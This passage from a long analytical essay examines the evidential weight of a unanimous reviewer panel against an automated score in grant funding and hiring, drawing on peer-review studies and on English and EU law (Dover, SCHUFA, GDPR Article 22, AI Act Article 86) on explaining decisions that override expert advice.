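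A standard correction for correlated votes does not fix the problem either. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if the correlation between voters' correctness is γ, the vote share of *n* voters varies as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. For five reviewers and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 2.8. But the formula does not measure how far to trust a unanimous vote. In the model above, the correlation between any two reviewers' correctness equals *c*. When *c* is 20 per cent, five unanimous reviewers carry less weight than two independent reviewers who agree, whose weight would be 5.4 to 1.

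### Do real reviewers agree because they are right?

Studies of peer review don't measure *c*, but they do measure how much reviewers agree, and most find rather little agreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders to estimate how much of the variation in individual scores reflects differences between applications, rather than the choice of reviewers and other noise. The estimates ranged from 18 to 29 per cent, depending on the funder. To reach 75 per cent, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would have to average the scores of between 8 and 14 independent reviewers per application. They used between 3 and 5 on average.

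Low agreement suggests that reviewers are not simply copying one another. In the model, the votes of two independent reviewers who are each right 70 per cent of the time correlate at only 0.16. With *c* at 20 per cent, the correlation rises to 0.33. The Norwegian figures, 0.18 to 0.29, fall between the two. The comparison is loose because those reviewers gave scores from 1 to 7 instead of yes-or-no votes, but the data look compatible with both independent judgement and a damaging amount of shared error.

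Agreement rates alone cannot show how much a unanimous vote should count. Independent reviewers who are right 75 per cent of the time produce scores with a correlation of 0.25. Reviewers who are right 60 per cent of the time, and share a signal in a fifth of cases, produce scores with a correlation of 0.23. A funder could hardly distinguish the two panels by their scores, yet a unanimous vote of five favours the verdict by 243 to 1 in the first panel and by about 2 to 1 in the second.

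The panel's discussion also matters. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed. The group's results on discussion, which Carnes and Pier (2017) report in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, are more worrying for anyone who relies on unanimity. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same applications.

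Members of each panel reached a shared view through discussion, but that view differed from panel to panel. If the discussions had mainly uncovered facts about the applications, the panels should have moved closer together. This is about the closest the evidence comes to showing the effect of a shared signal. A serious limitation is that every application in the research had eventually won funding, some only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers may separate good proposals from hopeless ones quite well and still fail to rank the good ones.

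Experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, suggest that separate committees agree more often than chance would predict. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers gave a sample of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the 2014 committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. Committees choosing at random would have agreed on less than a quarter. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0 per cent of the papers, compared with about 35 per cent for random choices. Conference submissions vary more in quality than the NIH applications did, which may explain why separate committees agreed at NeurIPS but not in the NIH case.

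Discussion also has benefits that agreement figures don't capture. One panel member may point out a flaw that nobody else had noticed, which helps everyone judge better. *Jury Theorems* describes this as members pooling their sources, which makes them better informed and more alike. Hesselberg and colleagues add a more sceptical reading, that deference to authority can narrow the range of scores without adding information. It is safer to multiply the evidence from five votes cast before the members met than from five cast afterwards, even if each later vote is more likely to be right.

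The assumption that reviewers are right 70 per cent of the time also needs defending, and it may be too high near the funding line. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which worse panel scores were associated with fewer citations and patents. A reanalysis found that this predictive power came from the top 2 per cent of scores, with essentially no signal between 2 and 20 per cent, where funders usually draw the line. If reviewers in that range are right 55 per cent of the time, five independent votes count only 2.7 to 1. However, citations are a narrow measure of a project's worth, and both analyses cover only funded grants, so they can't show how well reviewers spotted the projects that deserved rejection.

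### Does the system deserve its 90 per cent?

There is good evidence that software often beats people at making decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI alone outperformed people alone in decision tasks, and the two did about equally well in creative tasks. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people without it. But in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

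*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, found a similar loss with mostly older kinds of AI. Combining people and AI helped where people alone did better than the AI, and hurt where the AI alone did better. This is a good reason not to let a panel veto a good system, because people who can overrule it will sometimes do so wrongly. One weakness of the newer review is that AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. More importantly, an average over all cases doesn't show who was right when people and the AI disagreed, let alone when a unanimous panel of experts disagreed with the AI.

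The systems that researchers have tested in grant review fall far short of 90 per cent. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six language models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model's scores correlated at 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, whose scores correlated at 0.24 with one another. Its correlation with individual members of the funding panels was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. The model would have picked the human experts' preferred application from a pair 57 to 61 per cent of the time.

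If a system that is right 60 per cent of the time contradicts the invented panel, its output counts as evidence of only 1.5 to 1, which is weaker than one reviewer's opinion. The unanimous panel therefore outweighs the system even if all five reviewers always repeat the same signal. Choosing the better of two applications is not quite the same task as making a yes-or-no decision, but the difference in weight between the panel and the system is large.

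Two features of the study favor the panels. First, the panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which may explain some of their agreement. Thelwall and colleagues suggest another explanation, that regular panel members use the scale more consistently. Second, the models saw only two sections of each application, with nothing on the team or the costs. The funder required models that could run offline in a secure environment, which ruled out the strongest commercial systems. The results are therefore a poor guide to what those systems could do.

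Comparisons at conferences are a little more favourable. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three newer language models with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The models' ratings broadly tracked acceptance and rejection but not the finer distinctions among accepted papers. Their reviews criticised missing comparisons with earlier methods more often than human reviews did, and computing costs less often. If the models notice different faults, they may catch some that a panel overlooks. But a system's opinion can also depend on how it is set up. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), language-model reviewers given different personas, such as permissive or critical, often disagreed sharply with one another.

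The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses language models to identify weak proposals, which two human experts then check briefly. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that the foundation rejects a proposal without a full review only if the model and both experts judge it weak. Because all three must agree, such a rejection doesn't override the experts. The foundation also uses the model where peer review seems most reliable. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) found that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best.

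### What a reason has to add

Even if a funder's system really is 90 per cent accurate, the funder can't defend an override by quoting that figure. The system makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and whether it is right when it contradicts a unanimous panel depends on where those mistakes fall. If they all fall in the 8,295 cases where the reviewers were split, the system is right whenever it contradicts a unanimous panel. If instead it repeats all 24 mistakes that unanimous panels make, it is wrong in every such conflict. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent either way. To find out which kind of system it has, the funder would need to follow up the conflicts, and it can't learn how the projects it declined would have turned out unless it funds some of them anyway.

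Software that learned from the funder's past decisions tends towards the second kind. If earlier panels undervalued applicants from small universities, the system will have learned to do the same, and it won't flag the mistake when a new panel repeats it. If the funder measured accuracy by comparing the system's outputs with panels' decisions, "90 per cent accurate" means that the system matched the panels nine times in ten. Every conflict then counts as an error by the system, so the funder can't use the figure to show that the panel was wrong.

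A useful reason gives a fact about the particular case that the accuracy figure leaves out. The funder might say that the system found another grant already paying for the same work, which the reviewers could not have known, or that all five reviewers relied on a pilot result with an arithmetical error. In the model, the second reason moves the case from the independent group, where unanimity counts 69 to 1, to the group with a shared signal, where it counts at most 2.3 to 1, and less once someone has shown the signal to be faulty. Either claim is specific enough for the applicant to check.

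The same test can also favour the panel. In the invented case, the reviewers knew about the applicant's career break and the formula had no input for it. Even if the formula had an excellent record, that record would come mostly from applicants without such breaks, so it would be weak evidence that the formula scored her accurately. Unless the funder has other information about her project, the most likely explanation for the conflict is that the panel knew something the formula didn't take into account.

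All of this assumes that the panel and the system are answering the same question, and that it has a right answer. The humanities reviewers judged the quality of projects, while Fox asked ChatGPT whether they related to DEI, and both could have been accurate. The invented funder and its reviewers may agree about how productive the applicant will be but disagree about whether someone who took a career break should have to compete on the same terms as everyone else. Neither the panel's five votes nor a better formula can settle that disagreement, because it is about what the scheme is for.

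## What must officials say when they reject a panel's advice?

Courts in England and the European Union have had to decide what explanation officials owe when they reject expert advice. None of the cases below involves an automated system, but the judges had to distinguish a real answer to the advice from a bare refusal to follow it, and anyone writing a rule on overrides would face the same task. The advisers were not always panels, since one was an ombudsman and others were council staff, while the European cases concern expert bodies.

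### A finding the minister disliked

In 1996 a British government department published a leaflet about a new pensions law. The leaflet said the government had wanted to remove any worries about the safety of company pensions, but the law did not guarantee those pensions. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints about government departments, found the leaflet inaccurate. The minister rejected her finding, and his department argued that people could be expected to look for fuller information than a short introductory leaflet. Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* describes how four people who had lost most of their pensions took him to court.

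The Court of Appeal ruled in 2008 that the minister could reject the Ombudsman's finding only if he had a "cogent" reason. Preferring his own view was not enough, even if that view was rational. A sensible minister might have thought the leaflet good enough if nobody had investigated it, but the Ombudsman had used her statutory powers to investigate and had found otherwise. The judges thought the minister had no adequate reason for rejecting her finding, and dismissed his appeal.

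This duty has limits. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases* records that the court rejected the view that an ombudsman's findings are binding until a judge quashes them. In *Equitable Members Action Group v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009), the High Court applied the cogent-reasons test directly to findings but not to recommendations. A minister who accepts that a department misled people but refuses the compensation the Ombudsman recommended has to justify the refusal in Parliament.

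In the invented grant example, the reviewers' advice to fund the project is a recommendation, but their view that a career break explains the applicant's thin track record is a finding. Under the *Bradley* approach, the funder could turn her down because it had run out of money, but it would need a reason for rejecting the reviewers' finding before it could treat her thin record as a sign of a weak researcher. Her score of 0.59 from the funder's formula is not a sufficient reason, because it only restates the funder's own assessment.

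The analogy is weaker for a panel that a funder convenes voluntarily, because the judges in *Bradley* relied on the fact that Parliament had given the Ombudsman the job of making such findings. It is stronger for a panel that a statute requires, but a company's interview panel has no comparable mandate.

### Councillors who overruled their officers

In England, committees of local councillors decide planning applications with advice from the council's professional planning officers. Officers in South Cambridgeshire advised against a 3,000-seat football stadium in the Green Belt, the protected countryside around some English cities. The councillors approved it anyway and gave no reasons. Local Government Lawyer's *Appeal judges quash football stadium permission over failure to give reasons* reports that Chris Oakley, a local resident, challenged the permission and won.

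English law imposes no general duty to give reasons. In the dental institute case, Mr Justice Sedley allowed exceptions where a decision looks "aberrant", so odd that it calls for an explanation, or where it affects an interest that the law values very highly, such as liberty. Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) explains how the Court of Appeal loosened this test. The judges required reasons for the stadium decision even though they did not think it aberrant. Lord Justice Sales, who later gave the lecture on automated governance, held that the council had an "onus of justification" because it had departed from its development plan and from Green Belt policy, though either departure would have been enough for him.

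Lord Justice Elias gave more weight to the rejected advice. He thought that when a committee disagrees with a very experienced officer's careful recommendation on a matter important to many people, it should give some explanation. But he treated the disagreement as one factor among several. Neither judge held that rejecting advice always creates a duty to give reasons.

The fullest worked example is the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). A developer wanted to build 521 homes in a valley within a protected landscape near Dover. In a report of about 135 pages, planning officers recommended approving only 365, removing the homes from the part of the site where they thought the damage would be worst. The planning committee approved all 521. According to the minutes, supporters feared that a smaller scheme might not be viable and believed that "effective screening"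 could minimise the damage to the landscape.

The officers had already dealt with both points. The council's economic advisers had considered the developer's objections and still thought the smaller scheme viable. The officers had also advised that screening would become largely ineffective over time. The committee was free to disagree, but the minutes did not show why its members had rejected this advice or whether they had understood it.

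Under the standard that Lord Carnwath set out for the court, reasons may be brief and need to cover only the main issues in dispute, but they must leave no genuine doubt about what the authority decided and why. Councillors who follow their officers' report may not need to add anything, while those who reject it normally need to explain only the points on which they differ. This is close to a legal definition of a contrastive reason. The funder would have to say something about the career break, but it would not have to review the whole application again.

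The court quashed, or cancelled, the permission. The council had asked for a milder remedy, a declaration that it had broken the law, and wanted to supply its reasons afterwards. The judges refused because the missing reasons were central to justifying the scheme. They also noted that the council had not tried to formulate its reasons in the years since it issued the permission. They would not assume that the views of three councillors recorded in the minutes were those of the whole committee.

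*Dover* is weaker authority than it might appear on when the duty to give reasons arises. The council had admitted breaking environmental regulations that required it to publish its main reasons, so the court did not strictly need to decide whether it would have owed them anyway. Lord Carnwath nevertheless approved *Oakley*. He expected the duty to arise typically where a council grants permission against its officers' advice and despite substantial public opposition, for a project that departs in a major way from important policies. A single declined grant would rarely meet that description. The hypothetical applicant's rejection drew no substantial public opposition, and the funder followed its policy exactly.

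A better precedent for her is *Doody*, an older House of Lords case that the *Dover* judgment relies on. The Home Secretary used to receive a recommendation from the trial judge and then set the minimum time a murderer had to serve before the Parole Board could consider release. The Law Lords held that the prisoner was entitled to know both the recommendation and the Home Secretary's reasons. Lord Mustill said that where the Home Secretary set a different period from the one the judge recommended, those reasons were bound to include why he had taken a different view. The case differs from hers because the Home Secretary overruled a single judge rather than a panel, and a prisoner's liberty matters more than a grant. But the right to know the recommendation is essential for anyone in the applicant's position, because she can't ask why the funder departed from its reviewers unless somebody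 tells her what they recommended.

### When the adviser is a scientific committee

One case in EU law involved a true panel. Farmers in Europe had fed pigs and poultry an antibiotic called virginiamycin for about thirty years to make them grow faster. Denmark banned it for fear that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass on their resistance, making related drugs ineffective in people. *Taking Reasoning Seriously* (Paskalev, 2012) recounts how the European Commission referred the Danish evidence to its standing advisers, the Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition. The committee saw no new evidence that the practice would compromise human medicine, and concluded that the data did not justify Denmark's immediate action. The Commission proposed an EU-wide ban anyway, and the Council, which is made up of member governments, adopted it in December 1998.

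Pfizer, the only producer in the world at the time according to *Precautionary Principle*, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The court held in 2002 that the institutions could disregard their scientific committee's opinion, but had to give reasons at a scientific level at least comparable with that of the opinion. This is more demanding than the English standard, under which a plain sentence on the right point may be enough. The Council still met it. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including the complaint about reasons, according to a summary on InforMEA, an online collection of environmental law.

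The Council could ban the drug without saying its scientists were wrong. Paskalev explains that a careful scientist with weak evidence of harm will usually not conclude that the harm exists, but a regulator with the same evidence still has to decide whether to permit the product in the meantime. The invented funder could likewise reserve its scheme for people with an established record without disputing the reviewers' finding about the career break.

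On Paskalev's reading, the judges used their 519-paragraph judgment to examine whether the Council had enough evidence and whether its conclusion followed, without deciding the scientific question themselves. If he is right, people who are not experts can enforce a duty to answer experts, because they can check an inference without repeating the research. An appeal committee at the funder could do the same, but a bare score would give it little to check. However accurate the formula, a score contains no argument to compare with the reviewers' comments. Comparing the scientific level of the official's reasons with that of the panel's advice would also be a poor safeguard on its own, since a language model can now easily produce expert-sounding paragraphs. The committee would have to rely mainly on checking whether the conclusion follows.

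Paskalev adds that reasons commit the body that gives them. If a government says it subsidises strawberry growers to improve public health, and strawberries turn out to be unhealthy, it will be under pressure to stop. If it had given rural development as its reason, the discovery would make no difference. Similarly, a funder that says it requires an established record "whatever interrupted it" will find it hard to make an exception next year for someone whose record was interrupted by illness. If the funder gives only the figure 0.59, it commits itself only to doing the same calculation again.

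The EU's rules on medicines have a much simpler test for when officials must explain themselves. The European Medicines Agency gives an opinion on whether to authorise a new medicine, and the Commission then drafts the decision. Under an amendment that EU Monitor reproduces, the Commission has 15 days to prepare its draft and must attach a detailed explanation of its reasons if the draft differs from the agency's opinion. Any difference is enough, so nobody has to argue about whether the decision was aberrant or the public opposition substantial. The same test would be easy to apply to automated systems, since a computer can flag every case in which the output conflicts with the panel's recommendation. Because the explanation must accompany the draft, officials have to write it while they can still change their minds.

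### Why unanimity calls for fuller reasons

When councillors follow their officers' report, an English court will normally infer that they did so for the reasons in the report. If they reject its advice, the report does not explain why, so the rejection counted in favour of a duty to give reasons in both *Oakley* and *Dover*.

The same logic applies to votes, although none of these cases depended on how a panel had voted. Suppose four of the five reviewers recommend the project, while the fifth writes that the pilot study was too small to support the design. If the funder declines the application, it can adopt the fifth reviewer's objection as its reason. The applicant then receives a reason from someone who read her proposal, and she can answer it. If all five recommend funding, the panel has given no reason to decline, so the funder has to give its own.

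EU courts have considered a similar case in which experts disagreed with each other. A veterinary committee had recommended a particular classification for the hormone progesterone, but the Commission had differing opinions from other sources. A lower court held the EU liable because the Commission had not put forward a proposal in time. According to the appeal ruling, as given on the legal research site Lexploria, the lower court had referred only to the committee's opinion and had not explained why the Commission was obliged to follow it despite the others. An official who has a conflicting expert opinion on file is therefore in a better position than one who simply disagrees with a united panel.

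A funder that adopts a dissenting reviewer's objection should still say why that reviewer persuaded it when the other four did not. It must also have adopted the objection at the time of the decision. It isn't enough for its lawyers to find the dissenting review in the file a year later. If a funder needs only one dissenter to justify an override, it may be tempted to appoint someone likely to dissent. Reviewers might also hide their doubts if they know that a united panel is harder to override, which would make unanimity less informative.

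This argument holds even if a unanimous panel is wrong. If all five reviewers made the same mistake, someone still has to find it before the funder can rely on it, though one sentence may then answer all of them. If they backed the project on five separate grounds, a funder that disputes its quality may have five arguments to answer. A funder that declines for policy reasons can answer either panel in one sentence. Unanimity means the funder has to find a reason that no panel member has offered, but its letter may be no longer than one about a split vote.

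### When the official is following a score

If the system gives only a score, a deploying body cannot justify its decision by saying that it treated the system as a fifth reviewer and preferred the system's advice to the panel's. The score contains no reasoning for the body to adopt, and the councillors' position in *Dover* failed for the same reason.

The reply has more force when a language model supplies a written objection. Suppose the objection is that another grant is already paying for the same work. If an official looks up the other grant, confirms the overlap and declines the application on that ground, the funder has a good reason. How the model arrived at the objection no longer matters much, because the official has checked and adopted it. If the official pastes the objection into the letter without checking, the funder has sent the applicant a reason that nobody at the funder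 held.

Officials do not always defer to software. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) discusses three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in all. The participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation by a single personnel officer and a numerical prediction of future performance. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when they believed that an algorithm had produced it than when they believed a person had. The civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to follow it when they believed it came from an algorithm, perhaps because a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had recently been in the news.

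But in the second experiment, participants were more inclined to rely on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan name instead of a Dutch one. An official who follows the score in some cases and the human assessment in others can hide a prejudice by saying only that the score was low. To expose the prejudice, the official would have to explain why they followed the score over the human assessment in this case, and a reviewer would need to compare that explanation with other cases. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that existing English law could be used to challenge an official who follows a system without thinking, for example because the official ignored relevant facts or failed to make proper inquiries. When they wrote, no court had applied those principles to the problem.

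Giving reasons can also take more work when officials rely on software. In *Oakley*, Sales LJ worried that the duty to give reasons might slow down planning and discourage public-spirited people from serving as councillors. Lord Carnwath answered in *Dover* that councillors must have rational grounds for their decisions anyway, so the only question is when they have to disclose them. This answer works for people who have deliberated, but an official who declines an application because it scored 0.59 may have no grounds for rejecting the reviewers' view of that applicant, and so nothing further to disclose. To comply, the official's organisation would have to pay someone to read the review and think about it, which takes longer than writing down reasons someone already has.

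Giving reasons after a decision raises a related difficulty. The court in *Dover* distrusted late reasons because it is hard to reconstruct what a committee had in mind. A fixed formula doesn't have this problem, as anyone with the inputs and the weights can repeat the calculation years later and get the same 0.59. The funder could therefore safely supply the explanation afterwards. But if nobody considered the career break before the refusal went out, any justification the funder later writes about it is new, even if the funder can reproduce the score exactly.

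Where the formula is binding, even a conscientious official can't fully meet the *Dover* standard. The official could explain the points of difference very well, conclude that the reviewers were right, and still have to send the refusal. To copy the medicines rule, the funder would have to treat the formula's result as a draft and give someone the power to change it after reading what the panel wrote.

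## What do laws on automated decisions require when people and system disagree?

Laws on automated decisions apply to a binding formula as well as to the official who reports its result, but none of the rules below expressly requires a deploying body to explain why its system prevailed over a panel. The European Union's AI Act comes close. Legislators wrote many of these laws out of concern that no person would look at a case at all, and their usual remedy is to bring a person in. They did not plan for a system that overrules five reviewers who have already examined the case.

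### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as being able to contest the decision and have a human look at it. Under Article 15, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

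The leading ruling on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score to her and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

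The judges held that the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. A German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave people unable to find out how their score was calculated. SCHUFA had the details but would not have been required to disclose them, and the bank generally did not have them, even if it was required to provide them.

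Under this ruling, if the invented funder bought its 0.59 score from a software company and declined everyone below 0.60, the company could not avoid Article 22 by saying that the funder decides. The ruling helps institutional grantees less, because the GDPR protects individuals. A university whose project loses its funding has no right under Article 15 to learn how the software scored it.

### Does an earlier panel take the case outside the rule?

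The funder's lawyers would probably focus on the word "solely". They would argue that the process was not solely automated because five people read the application and wrote about it. The applicant could answer that the reviewers made no difference, because the funder would have declined her at a score of 0.59 whatever they wrote.

She has the better argument. In the SCHUFA case, the judges looked at how far the score determined the outcome, and in her case the score determined it completely. But SCHUFA is an imperfect precedent, because no panel had taken OQ's side. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and that the judges relied on the German court's description to find that lenders drew strongly on those scores. Another court might hear different evidence about a funder and its reviewers.

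That evidence could be awkward where the panel's mark goes into the formula. In the earlier variant, where that mark counts for a fifth of the total, an applicant with a system score below 0.50 loses even with full marks from the panel, and one with 0.75 or more wins even with no marks. The panel can change the result only between those scores. An applicant at 0.45 can therefore say that the system alone caused her rejection, while one at 0.59 may have lost because the reviewers gave her a mediocre mark. If a court looked at the funder's practice as a whole and most applicants fell in the middle band, it might find that the funder does not draw strongly enough on the score. The applicant at 0.45 would then lose her protection because the panel could affect other applicants' results, even though it could not have changed hers.

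If an official considers the panel's reviews and then sides with the system, the decision is not solely automated, so the GDPR's ban on such decisions and its duty to explain the logic may both not apply. Oddly, the GDPR would then give the applicant less explanation than if nobody had considered the panel's view. This may not matter much for a public body, because the duties on officials described in the previous section can apply instead. A hiring manager at a private company usually has no such duties.

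In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green found the same weakness in many other laws. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies as they stood in about 2021. Twenty of them restricted or regulated solely automated decisions. Some, such as those of Kenya and Argentina, prohibited these decisions by default, as the GDPR does, while Brazil and Québec allowed them with protections. Green objected that, at least as worded, these laws did not apply if a human was even nominally involved, so institutions had a reason to add a person who approves whatever the system produces. He also noted that the laws did not cover many of the most controversial public uses, such as those in criminal justice and child welfare, because a human already made the final decision.

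Regulators had tried to prevent such evasion. European data protection authorities said that human oversight had to be more than "a token gesture", and in 2020 the UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Neither defined meaningful involvement precisely. Green drew three requirements from these and similar documents. A person overseeing a system must have the authority to disagree with it, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information herself instead of relying on its output.

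The grant reviewers may have met the last condition better than any official who signs a letter, since they read the whole application before there was a score to rely on. But they had no authority to change the outcome and probably did not know how the formula worked. A strong answer to the funder's lawyers is that the reviewers assessed the applicant but never oversaw the formula, so their work should not count as the human involvement that takes a case outside the rule.

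### What the applicant could find out

If she gets past the threshold, a 2025 case before the same court addresses how much the company must tell her. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

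The judges ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of his data it used and how. They suggested that it could be appropriate to tell him how much the result would have changed with different data. Sending him the algorithm would not be enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

The funder could easily give the grant applicant this much by sending her the sum and the track record score she would have needed to get funded, but she would still not know why her career break was given no weight.

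The judgment's words "actually applied", as quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz notizen, make faithfulness a legal requirement. A funder that blamed a lack of novelty when the applicant had fallen short on her track record would break the rule, however plausible its letter sounded. The American termination letters would have done badly under the same standard. But because the panel's view played no part in the formula, a faithful account of the formula need not mention it.

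She could argue that the word "procedure" calls for a fuller explanation. The funder's procedure included a panel, she might say, so an honest description has to mention that the panel recommended funding and that the rules gave its recommendation no weight. This argument is reasonable, but the ruling concerned a credit score and involved no reviewers. Her case for having the panel mentioned would be stronger if its mark went into the formula, for example as a fifth of the score, because the mark would then be part of the data about her that the funder used.

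SCHUFA could no longer withhold its weights just by claiming a trade secret. A company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. A funder that bought its system therefore cannot refuse an applicant's request for information just because the supplier won't allow disclosure, although a regulator may see the weights when the applicant does not.

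None of this gives her a justification, and the rest of the GDPR goes only a little further. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, not in Article 22. In the SCHUFA case, the judges said that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide at least human intervention and a chance to state one's view and challenge the decision. They did not include an explanation in that list. However, according to AlgoSoc, the court's adviser in that case, Advocate General Pikamäe, had interpreted Article 15 as covering both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result".

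Guidance from the European data protection authorities comes closer to calling for a justification. The authorities recommended that organisations tell people why they consider certain categories of data and why a profile is relevant to the decision, and said that a lender relying on a credit score should be able to explain its rationale. To follow this advice, the funder would have to defend its choice to give track record half the weight, which is more than it has done so far. But it could give every applicant the same defence. The authorities also offered these suggestions as good practice.

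Machine-generated explanations may not meet even the narrower standard. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of these explanations for an invented credit application. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study had nine usable questionnaires and six interviews, too few to show what lawyers in general would think.

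One method State and colleagues tested is the contrastive explanation, which is easy to confuse with a contrastive reason. A contrastive explanation describes a similar case that would have had a different result, such as "With 0.42 for track record, you would have been funded." This compares the applicant with an imaginary applicant who has a slightly better record, but she needs a comparison between the funder's decision and the panel's recommendation.

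A less technical part of Article 15 could help her more, because it entitles people to the personal data that an organisation holds about them, whether or not the organisation uses automation. The reviewers' comments on her career break look like personal data about her, so she has a good argument for seeing them. Her access must not harm other people's rights, and the funder might remove the reviewers' names. She would still learn what advice the funder had rejected, as the prisoner in *Doody* was entitled to do.

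Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised a European Commission proposal that would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) welcomed a compromise text circulating among the member states, which seemed to have dropped the change. The member states later agreed their negotiating position. Two summaries of it, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, describe several amendments to the GDPR but do not mention Article 22. The European Parliament still had to settle its position before it could negotiate with the member states.

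### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation without using the word "solely". As DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces the article, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements".

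This fits a company's interview panel much better than the GDPR does. Suppose three interviewers unanimously recommend a candidate, a language model ranks her near the bottom, and a manager follows the ranking. Even though the manager made the final decision, the company would have to reveal that the model's ranking outweighed the interviewers' recommendation to describe the software's role honestly. If it wrote only that "AI tools supported our assessment", the explanation would be neither clear nor meaningful.

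Whether the company must also say why it preferred the ranking depends on what the "main elements" of a decision include. The candidate could argue that three people wanted to hire her, so nobody can describe the main elements of the refusal without saying what outweighed their view. The company could answer that the article covers the elements of the decision it took, and that advice it rejected is not one of them. It might add that EU legislators wrote a duty to answer experts into the law on medicines but not into this article. The company's reading is possible, but the candidate's fits the purpose of the right better, because an explanation that omits the strongest point in her favor gives her little basis for challenging the refusal.

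The grant applicant is less likely to benefit. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of fields where stand-alone systems count as high-risk, and a research grant does not fit easily into any of them. The Act may not cover the funder's formula at all, since its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The applicant may therefore have no right to an explanation under the Act, even though the formula is the easiest system to explain.

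Article 86 also doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right. A candidate whom software rejected without any human involvement might therefore have to rely on the GDPR and receive only an explanation of how the company used her data. For people whom a panel supported, Article 86 is mainly useful in cases the GDPR doesn't cover, where a person chose to follow the system.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and disregard their output. This helps ensure that a manager can side with the interviewers against the system, but it does not oblige her to explain why if she follows the system instead.

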